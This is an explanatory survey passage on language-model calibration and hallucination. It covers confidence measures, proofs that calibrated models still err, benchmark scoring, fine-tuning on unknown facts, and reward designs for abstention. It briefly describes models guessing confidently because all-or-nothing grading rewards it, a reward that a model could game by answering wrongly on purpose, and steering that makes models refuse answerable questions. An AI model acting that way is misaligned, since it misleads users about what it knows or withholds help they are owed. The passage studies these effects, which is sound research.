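Lehmann and colleagues' Gaussian process on fixed satellite-image encoders is another example. Both projects use features from models that were not pretrained to preserve distances, so the new layers can detect only the differences those features happen to retain.

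Constraining the pretrained model itself requires changing its weights. Liu and colleagues did this with BERT, which has about 110 million weights, far fewer than today's large language models.

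## Language model confidence on unfamiliar questions

A large language model can answer a question about an invented person as fluently as one about a famous person. The scaling argument for ReLU networks does not explain this, because it relies on multiplying the input by ever larger numbers, which can't be done to a question. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs one logit for each possible next token. The number of possible questions up to a given length is finite, so the logits have a largest value.

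### A limit on the logits

Many language models also limit the logits directly, by normalising the hidden state just before the last layer. In root-mean-square normalisation, a hidden state $h$ with $d$ numbers becomes

$$u = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad z_k = \langle w_k,\ g \odot u \rangle$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive constant, $g$ is a learned scale for each number, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $w_k$ holds the last layer's weights for token $k$.

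A bound follows by derivation from this formula alone. The squared length of $u$ is $\sum_i h_i^2$ divided by $\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2 + \epsilon$, which is never more than $d$. An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so for any two tokens

$$z_k - z_l = \langle g \odot (w_k - w_l),\ u \rangle \leq \sqrt{d}\,\lVert g \odot (w_k - w_l) \rVert$$

The right side depends only on the trained weights. Multiplying $h$ by 1,000 leaves $u$ almost unchanged, so the logits cannot keep growing as they do in a ReLU classifier. Rashid and colleagues made the same point about layer normalisation.

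But the limit is far too high to prevent near-certainty. With $d = 4{,}096$ and a weight difference of length 1, the gap can reach 64. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token whose logit is 20 higher than all the others has a probability of 99.98%.

High confidence on an unfamiliar question must therefore come from associations the model learned in training. It learns from text about people that "was born in" precedes a place and that certain surnames go with certain countries. A question about an invented person has the same wording as thousands of questions with real answers, so it activates the same associations.

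### Three measures of confidence

Researchers measure a language model's confidence in at least three ways, and each can mislead. Suppose someone asks for the birthplace of Joris Velderkant, an invented Belgian chess player, and the model answers "Velderkant was born in Antwerp".

Token probability is the probability the model gives to the words it writes. Suppose it answers a question with a five-word sentence that names a city, and the words have probabilities of 99%, 98%, 99%, 97% and 30%. Their geometric mean is 77%, although the city had only 30%, because most of the sentence was predictable from grammar. Token probability can also be too low when the model has learned the answer, because the model splits probability between phrasings such as "Antwerp" and "the city of Antwerp".

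Researchers can avoid that problem by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often the answers mean the same thing. This agreement depends on the sampling temperature, which divides the logits as in temperature scaling. If the model gives Antwerp a probability of 30% and seven other cities 10% each, about 30% of the answers name Antwerp at a temperature of 1, but about 92% do at a temperature of 0.25. Even at a temperature of 1, agreement is high if the model strongly associates Belgian chess players with Antwerp, and repeating that association adds no evidence that the answer is correct.

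Agreement among a model's repeated answers is better evidence of knowledge when no wrong answer stands out. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), which shows that it was guessing.

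Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. A reply of "95%" is also generated text, so it need not match the 30% probability that the model gave to Antwerp. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew various players, films, songs and cities. The model favoured "yes" over "no" even for names where it had answered every test question incorrectly.

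### Pretrained models on multiple-choice questions

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported early, fairly encouraging results from Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text. When a question listed its possible answers with letters, the largest models' probabilities for the letters were well calibrated on a broad range of tests, including one designed to invite false answers. Calibration was generally better in larger models and with solved examples in the prompt.

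Listing the options stops a model from dividing its probability among different phrasings of the same answer, but it also guarantees that one of the listed answers is right. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the largest model chose this option too rarely, and 20 solved examples did not help. A question about an invented person also requires the model to reject every specific answer.

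The researchers then had each model judge answers it had generated. When the largest model gave an answer more than a 50% chance of being true, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Without solved examples, however, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Models of every size were better at judging smaller models' answers than their own.

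In a third experiment, they added an output that predicts, before the model answers, whether it will answer correctly. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were right as the target. They trained one version on trivia alone and another on the first four tasks in the table, then tested both on all five. Always predicting 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia: AUROC | Trained on trivia: Brier score | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Trained on four tasks: Brier score |
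|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86.4% | 0.151 | 87.3% | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 92.8% | 0.194 | 98.7% | 0.042 |
| Completing a passage | 60.6% | 0.431 | 85.3% | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 68.7% | 0.164 | 88.1% | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 62.4% | 0.200 | 75.2% | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the version trained on trivia ranked questions very well, but its probabilities were much less accurate than those of the version also trained on arithmetic. On passages, it gave low probabilities to almost everything and did worse than a constant prediction of 50%. Its errors on new tasks were mostly underconfident. After training on four tasks, the predictions for the word problems became overconfident instead. Unfamiliar tasks made the predicted confidence unreliable but did not consistently raise it.

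### What post-training changes

Companies turn a pretrained model, or base model, into a chat assistant by post-training it, usually first on examples of good responses and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. Rewards affect probabilities differently from cross-entropy. Suppose that on one type of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and a right answer scores 1 point. A model that picks A 70% of the time scores $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$ points on average, while one that always picks A scores 0.70. The reward therefore pushes A's probability towards 100%, while cross-entropy would push it towards 70%.

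Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF version of their model looked badly miscalibrated, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. They warned that more intensive training could cause miscalibration that no temperature would correct. OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, also show that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but no longer was after reinforcement learning.

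Models still differ after post-training in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on answers it gave an average probability of 96%. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) studied calibration over the meanings of answers instead of single tokens. Base models were well calibrated in this sense, including some with a billion parameters or fewer. To isolate the effect of post-training, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were both trained with cross-entropy, and both were better calibrated than a version that also went through direct preference optimisation,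 which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

Reasoning step by step before answering could also make a model poorly calibrated. The researchers propose that a model is calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, which is harder if the answer depends on a long calculation. Many current models reason step by step, so results for base models that answer directly may not apply to them.

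The chat format may be part of the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested post-trained models only in that format, which left its effect unknown. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), these models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it, although the evidence for it is the same in both cases.

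### Why calibrated models still invent facts

A calibrated model can still generate falsehoods. If it gives each of 365 dates an equal probability of being someone's birthday, it is not overconfident, but a date sampled from these probabilities is wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues build a general argument on this. They divide all plausible statements into a valid set $\mathcal{V}$ and an erroneous set $\mathcal{E}$, assume that the training text contains only valid ones, and prove that

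$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the error rate of a classifier that uses the model's probabilities to answer "is it valid?". The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and the test set is half valid statements and half random errors. If a model cannot tell a person's true birthday from the 364 false ones, this classifier is wrong nearly half the time, so nearly all the birthdays the model generates are false.

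The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration at that one threshold. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the accepted statements and the total the training distribution assigns to them. If it isn't zero, rescaling these probabilities would lower the cross-entropy, so pretraining tends to make it small. A model can avoid errors only by making $\delta$ large, for example by always writing "I don't know".

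For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many errors to expect. Let $\text{sr}$ be the share of the $N$ training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} + \delta \geq \text{sr} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \frac{2}{M}$$

where $M$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. Facts seen once matter because their share estimates how often new text would mention a fact that the training examples lack. If 20% of birthday examples are of this kind, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms are small only for large datasets. With $\delta = 0$, the guaranteed error rate is 18% for 100 million examples and 7.7% for a million, and for 10,000 the bound falls below zero.

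Language models also make errors for reasons other than rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, answering 2 or 3, even though the word was in the prompt. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute such mistakes mainly to a poor model, and also list questions that differ from the training text as a cause.

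Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage it. They give 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine used such all-or-nothing grading. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

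$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. For $t = 0.5$ the penalty is 1 point, and for $t = 0.9$ it is 9. (For $t = 0.75$ the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.)

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as a statement that the document distribution contains. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version is less exposed to this objection because its valid set can include true statements that the training text lacks.

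The assumption that facts follow no pattern is a more practical limitation. A name often hints at a person's country or generation, and a model that uses such hints can make fewer errors on some questions than it would if the facts were random. The theorem also doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only what its database and calculator cover and says "I don't know" to everything else.

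The paper's claim about grading rests on the scoring rules and on the assumption that companies optimise for benchmarks. The paper does not compare models trained under different rules. All-or-nothing grading plausibly explains why models keep guessing, but the paper does not measure how much of the guessing it causes.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, released a benchmark in November 2025 that does penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0, which matches Kalai and colleagues' rule with $t = 0.5$. Totals are scaled to run from $-100$ to 100. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only two other models, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, scored above zero. The rest gave at least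 as many wrong answers as right ones.

By October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score, 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The new version dropped questions that most models had mastered, so easier questions do not explain the rise. Memorisation probably doesn't either, because although a tenth of the original questions are public, 86 models' scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

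The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The table combines figures from three editions that Artificial Analysis published. Several entries are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded scores and rates. The first three models were tested on the original questions and the last two on version 1.1.

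| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got about as many questions right as its predecessor but gave little more than half as many wrong answers, so it had improved at abstaining. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in its edition, according to Artificial Analysis, but rarely abstained. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in October 2026 but gave wrong answers to about two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. With no penalty for errors, it would rank above Gemini 4 Carbon.

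A model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate is not impressive by itself. In the edition before version 1.1, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The benchmark records whether a model answered but not how confident it was, so it doesn't test calibration in the strict sense.

### Features that mark a name as known

To abstain on the right questions, a model needs an internal signal that it lacks the answer. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's hidden state into a small number of active features from a large learned dictionary, to find such a signal in Gemma 2. They asked the model about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They labelled a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

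Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. In Gemma 2 2B, the separation was best from around the ninth layer. A feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". Such features were also active more often on songs released after the model's training data ended.

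Ferrando and colleagues then changed the features to test whether they affect behaviour. They put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes declined to answer. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline almost every time, and could make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but made the model invent details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The changes were large, about twice the normal size of the hidden state. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

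The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Attention heads copy information between positions in the text, and some of the model's later heads copy a person's attributes from the position of the name. These heads attend less to unknown names than to known ones, and strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names.

The researchers found the features in the base model, which had no chat training, so chat training seems to have linked an existing signal of familiarity to declining to answer.

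In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but features for familiar names suppress this refusal. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* recounts one of their tests, in which Claude at first declined a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but began to make up an answer when the researchers activated signals of familiarity.

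If this account is right, a model will usually refuse to answer a question about an invented name that looks unfamiliar. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains that the risk of a wrong answer is greatest when the name is familiar but the particular fact is not. A review of Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the answer. The account also predicts the opposite error, in which a rare name leads a model to decline a question it could have answered.

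Recognizing a name therefore doesn't guarantee that a model knows the fact, just as common features did not guarantee a correct classification in Postels and colleagues' tests. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a later replication, found an extreme case in Arabic, where the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Strengthening or weakening the familiarity features still had the same effect as it did for correct facts.

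Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that more directly tracks whether an answer is correct. They tested the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, excluding the questions it declined and comparing its right and wrong answers. The best feature they found is active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its activation just before the answer began separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 73.2%. The model's activations therefore contained some evidence that an answer would be wrong before the model gave it.

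## What fine-tuning on new facts does to a language model's confidence

Ferrando and colleagues found that chat training can link a base model's signal for unknown names to declining to answer. But fine-tuning on example responses that state facts the base model never learned can train it to give definite answers to questions it has no basis for answering.

### Sorting facts by what the model already knew

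In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. Their questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and covered 12 relations, such as where a person was born or which record label represents a musician.

To estimate what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For every prompt they recorded one greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at each step, and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

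| Category | Greedy answers (10) | Sampled answers (160) | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All right | Any result | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some right | Any result | 23% |
| Weakly known | All wrong | At least one right | 17% |
| Unknown | All wrong | All wrong | 36% |

An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly. When the researchers checked 100 answers that didn't match, about 10% were paraphrases of the reference or were either broader or narrower than it. The unknown category was still fairly reliable, since no fine-tuned model in their comparison by category got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

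Each fine-tuning set had 6,142 questions with correct answers, and the researchers varied the share of unknown questions from 0% to 100%. The test questions covered the same relations but shared no names or answers with the fine-tuning set. A fine-tuned model therefore had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining, so lower test accuracy meant it was using this knowledge less well.

### Slow learning, then lost accuracy

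The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the unknown examples from the fine-tuning set hardly changed test accuracy. After 50 epochs, the model reproduced every answer in the fine-tuning set, and the unknown examples lowered test accuracy. The largest drop was 14 points.

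Gekhman and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on one category at a time:

| Fine-tuned on | All test questions: stopped early | All test questions: 50 epochs | Highly known questions: stopped early | Highly known questions: 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
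| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on unknown facts alone, the model failed on 44% of the questions that the base model had answered correctly with all ten prompts. Fine-tuning on maybe-known examples worked best. When training stopped early, it gave 69.9% accuracy on maybe-known test questions, compared with 60.1% for fine-tuning on highly known examples, and accuracy on highly known questions was almost as high.

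A linear formula fitted the results of all the mixtures fairly well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the fine-tuning set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the set lowers the score by about 0.8 points.

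The harm also spread to seven relations that were absent from fine-tuning. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are located made the model worse at answering questions about who founded a company. The coefficient for unknown facts was smaller for these relations, at $-3.0$, and the largest drop was 6 points.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that this happens because fine-tuning trains the model to give the reference answer even when nothing it learned in pretraining supports it. The model could then learn a general tendency to answer without drawing on its knowledge. The spread to other relations fits this explanation. But the experiments measured accuracy rather than confidence, used a single model, and did not separate this tendency from simple forgetting.

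### The typical answer to an unfamiliar question

Experiments on unfamiliar questions give more direct evidence that fine-tuning teaches a general way of answering. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a model learns one "blind guess" for all the fine-tuning examples it cannot connect to its knowledge:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in U} L(P, s_i)$$

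$U$ is the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, and $s_i$ is the label or reward for example $i$. The formula resembles the optimal constant solution for classifiers, but it sums over only the unfamiliar examples instead of the whole training set. The model should fall back on this guess when it is later given an unfamiliar question.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice datasets that differed only in the labels of the unfamiliar questions. They measured unfamiliarity by how little probability the base model gave to the correct option. In the first dataset, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for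 C.

The next experiment used trivia questions with free-form answers. A model trained on the correct answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with the unfamiliar examples relabelled "I don't know", gave that response more often as the questions became less familiar. A third model was trained with as many of these labels, but spread across familiar and unfamiliar questions. It answered "I don't know" about equally often however familiar the question was, so the second model's behaviour depended on which examples had the label.

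The result for evenly spread letters shows that a model can guess blindly without being overconfident. But in a free-form answer the model still names one city or date, so even a calibrated guess is usually wrong, as with the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument.

Reinforcement learning changed the fallback in the same way. The researchers gave 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also lost 3 points, a random guess among four options scored better, at $-1.75$ on average, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, answering had a higher expected score only if the chance of being right exceeded 60%, and the model abstained on unfamiliar questions.

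### Confident errors about people the model never saw

A model may also fail to learn to guess blindly. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, with 44 million weights outside the embeddings, on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer. The attributes were random, so a model could not infer one from the others.

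The models first learned how common each attribute value was. Their loss then plateaued at the level expected of a model that had learned these frequencies but nothing about individuals. During this plateau, they developed the attention patterns needed to look up a person by name. They started to learn individual facts only after the plateau ended.

As soon as the models began to recall facts about people in the training data, they also began to make confident errors about people who were not in it. Zucchet and colleagues detected this from the loss. Suppose ten birthplaces are equally common. A model that gives each a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30 on an unseen person. If it instead gives an arbitrary city 60% and divides the rest equally, its average loss is 2.85. On 16,000 unseen people, the loss rose above the level a model would get by predicting from the overall frequency of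 each answer.

This differs from what Kang and colleagues observed, perhaps because their fine-tuning data contained examples that the model could not connect to its knowledge. In the biographies, every name belonged to someone whose facts the model could eventually learn, so it had little opportunity to learn how to respond to names it did not recognize. The models were still less confident about unseen people than about those in the training data, so their confidence still helped somewhat in judging which answers to trust.

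Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on new people. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. Fine-tuning on more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. When they fine-tuned a model on people it had rarely seen in pretraining, its performance did not collapse, and its accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

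The attention patterns barely changed during the collapse, which suggests that the model could still look up names but had lost some of the stored facts. A simple network with one hidden layer and no attention behaved the same way when the researchers trained it to match random vectors. Overwriting of stored facts could also explain part of the lost accuracy in PaLM 2-S, even if the model had no general tendency to answer questions whether or not it had stored the facts.

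### One new fact in unrelated answers

Training a model on even a single text can affect its answers to other questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords (*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, 2025). They trained models on one text at a time, placing it in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples. One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on this text, a model described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

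They call this effect priming and measure it by how much the keyword's probability rises in other contexts:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{other prompt})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{other prompt})}\right]$$

A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% gives the same score as a rise from 5% to 50%, so a keyword can have a high score and still be an unlikely answer. The effect was strongest for prompts on the same theme. A text about a colour had much less influence on prompts about countries or jobs.

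The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in the new text before training. Priming was common when this probability was below about 0.1% and rare when it was higher. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. A plausible reason is that learning a surprising word requires a larger change to the model. Raising a keyword's probability from 0.01% to 50% requires increasing its logit by 9.2 relative to the alternatives, compared with 2.2 for a keyword that starts at 10%.

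Sun and colleagues used two methods to reduce priming by 50% to 95% while the models still learned the new text. One method adds intermediate "stepping-stone" wording to the text, and the other discards the largest weight updates. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) criticises earlier studies for mixing types of knowledge in training and for testing mainly with short factual questions, making it hard to tell which new facts do the most harm.

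### Labelling unknown questions "I don't know"

The simplest protection is to stop fine-tuning early or to remove the unknown examples. Xie and colleagues found that calibration error also rose late in fine-tuning on ordinary science questions, so early stopping can help calibration more generally. But a dataset that covers many tasks may have no single good stopping point, and removing unknown examples loses a chance to teach the model to decline to answer.

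Gekhman and colleagues therefore took a fine-tuning set that was half unknown and relabelled the unknown half "I don't know". The table converts their results to outcomes per 100 test questions:

| Labels for unknown examples | Training | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Stopped early | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Correct answers | 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
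| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

With early stopping, relabelling removed about 35 wrong answers but also about 7 right ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns none, relabelling raises the score whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.19 points. With a penalty of 1 point, as in AA-Omniscience, it would raise the score from $-14$ to 14.

Some of the abstentions were unnecessary by the researchers' classification. Only 33% of the test questions were unknown to the base model, so at least 8 of the 41 withheld answers were to questions it had answered correctly at least once. Many of these may have involved weakly known facts, which fine-tuned models usually get wrong anyway.

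Relabelling also reduced the damage from long training. Accuracy on the questions the model attempted stayed at 61.8% after 50 epochs. This result doesn't settle why new facts are harmful, because relabelling removes both the unsupported assertions and the new facts that might overwrite old ones.

Sorting the full dataset to produce the labels took more than 15 million model responses, and the sorting would have to be repeated for another model because it would get different facts right. It is also unclear how well the abstention carries over to new topics. Gekhman and colleagues tested the model trained on relabelled data only on relations from its fine-tuning set, and Kang and colleagues drew their test questions from the same distribution as their fine-tuning data.

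### Leaving out unfamiliar details in longer answers

"I don't know" is a poor response to a request for a biography, because the model may get some of the facts right. Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, giving the model 2 points for each true fact and deducting 3 for each false one. Checking every fact during training would have been slow and expensive, so they trained a reward model to predict the score.

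A reward model also defaults to a typical score when it evaluates unfamiliar claims. The researchers first trained one on texts by GPT-3.5, which included true claims that the reward model could not verify. It learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores. They trained another on texts by its own base model, Llama 2 7B, whose claims about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false. This "conservative" reward model gave such claims low scores.

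The share of true facts in biographies was 47% after ordinary fine-tuning, 53% with the standard reward model and 64% with the conservative one. For summaries of films and books, the shares were 45%, 54% and 80%. The conservative version produced at least as many true facts as ordinary fine-tuning, so the improvement did not come from leaving out correct information overall. But the researchers trained each model for one kind of text and left more general tasks to future work.

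### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Another option is for the model to answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier score to the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

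When the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the model therefore earns the highest average reward by stating a confidence of $q = p$, the probability that the answer is right. That average reward is $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70%, and 0.40 if it states 100%.

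The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that honest probabilities give the best expected score. Using it alone would be risky, because a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Adding the reward for correctness removes this incentive. The same reward would not be enough with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, because its penalties are unbounded. An answer with an honest 50% confidence would then receive $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer.

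Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining two paragraphs, and removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets, including obscure trivia, mathematics and science:

| Training | Similar questions: accuracy | Similar questions: ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
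|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% | 54% |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% | 50% |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% | 68% |

The figures for the correctness-only reward are nearly the same as those of a model that reports 100% confidence in every answer. Adding the Brier score to the reward lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on similar questions and did not lower it on the other datasets. Calibration carried over only partly, since an expected calibration error of 21% is still large. On new datasets, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers to the same question tended to add up to more than 100%.

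The model trained with the Brier score wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but the reward improved its calibration more than the analysis did. The model trained only for correctness had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 46% on the other datasets, which fell to 39% when it was asked to write an analysis too. The model trained with the Brier score had an ECE of 26% without an analysis.

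After this training, answers are withheld only if a user sets a confidence threshold. With an AUROC of only 68% on new datasets, a threshold that removes most wrong answers would also remove many right ones.

Training on mathematics improved calibration on other subjects similarly, lowering ECE from 49% to 25%, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 52.5% to 50.9%. The researchers also tried fine-tuning the model on 500 example analyses before reinforcement learning. This lowered ECE on the other subjects to 18%, but accuracy dropped to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. The researchers suspect that the short fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it had learned.

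## What a confidence threshold can and cannot do for abstention

A confidence score prevents errors only if someone acts on it. In selective prediction, a system answers when its score $g(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) \geq \tau], \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) \geq \tau]\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \neq y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) \geq \tau]}$$

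If a system answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 16 of those answers wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2%. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs $c$, such as a doctor's time relative to the harm of a misdiagnosis. If the top answer for input $x$ has a probability $p(x)$ of being right, answering costs $1 - p(x)$ on average. It is cheaper than abstaining when

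$$1 - p(x) < c, \quad \text{or} \quad p(x) > 1 - c$$

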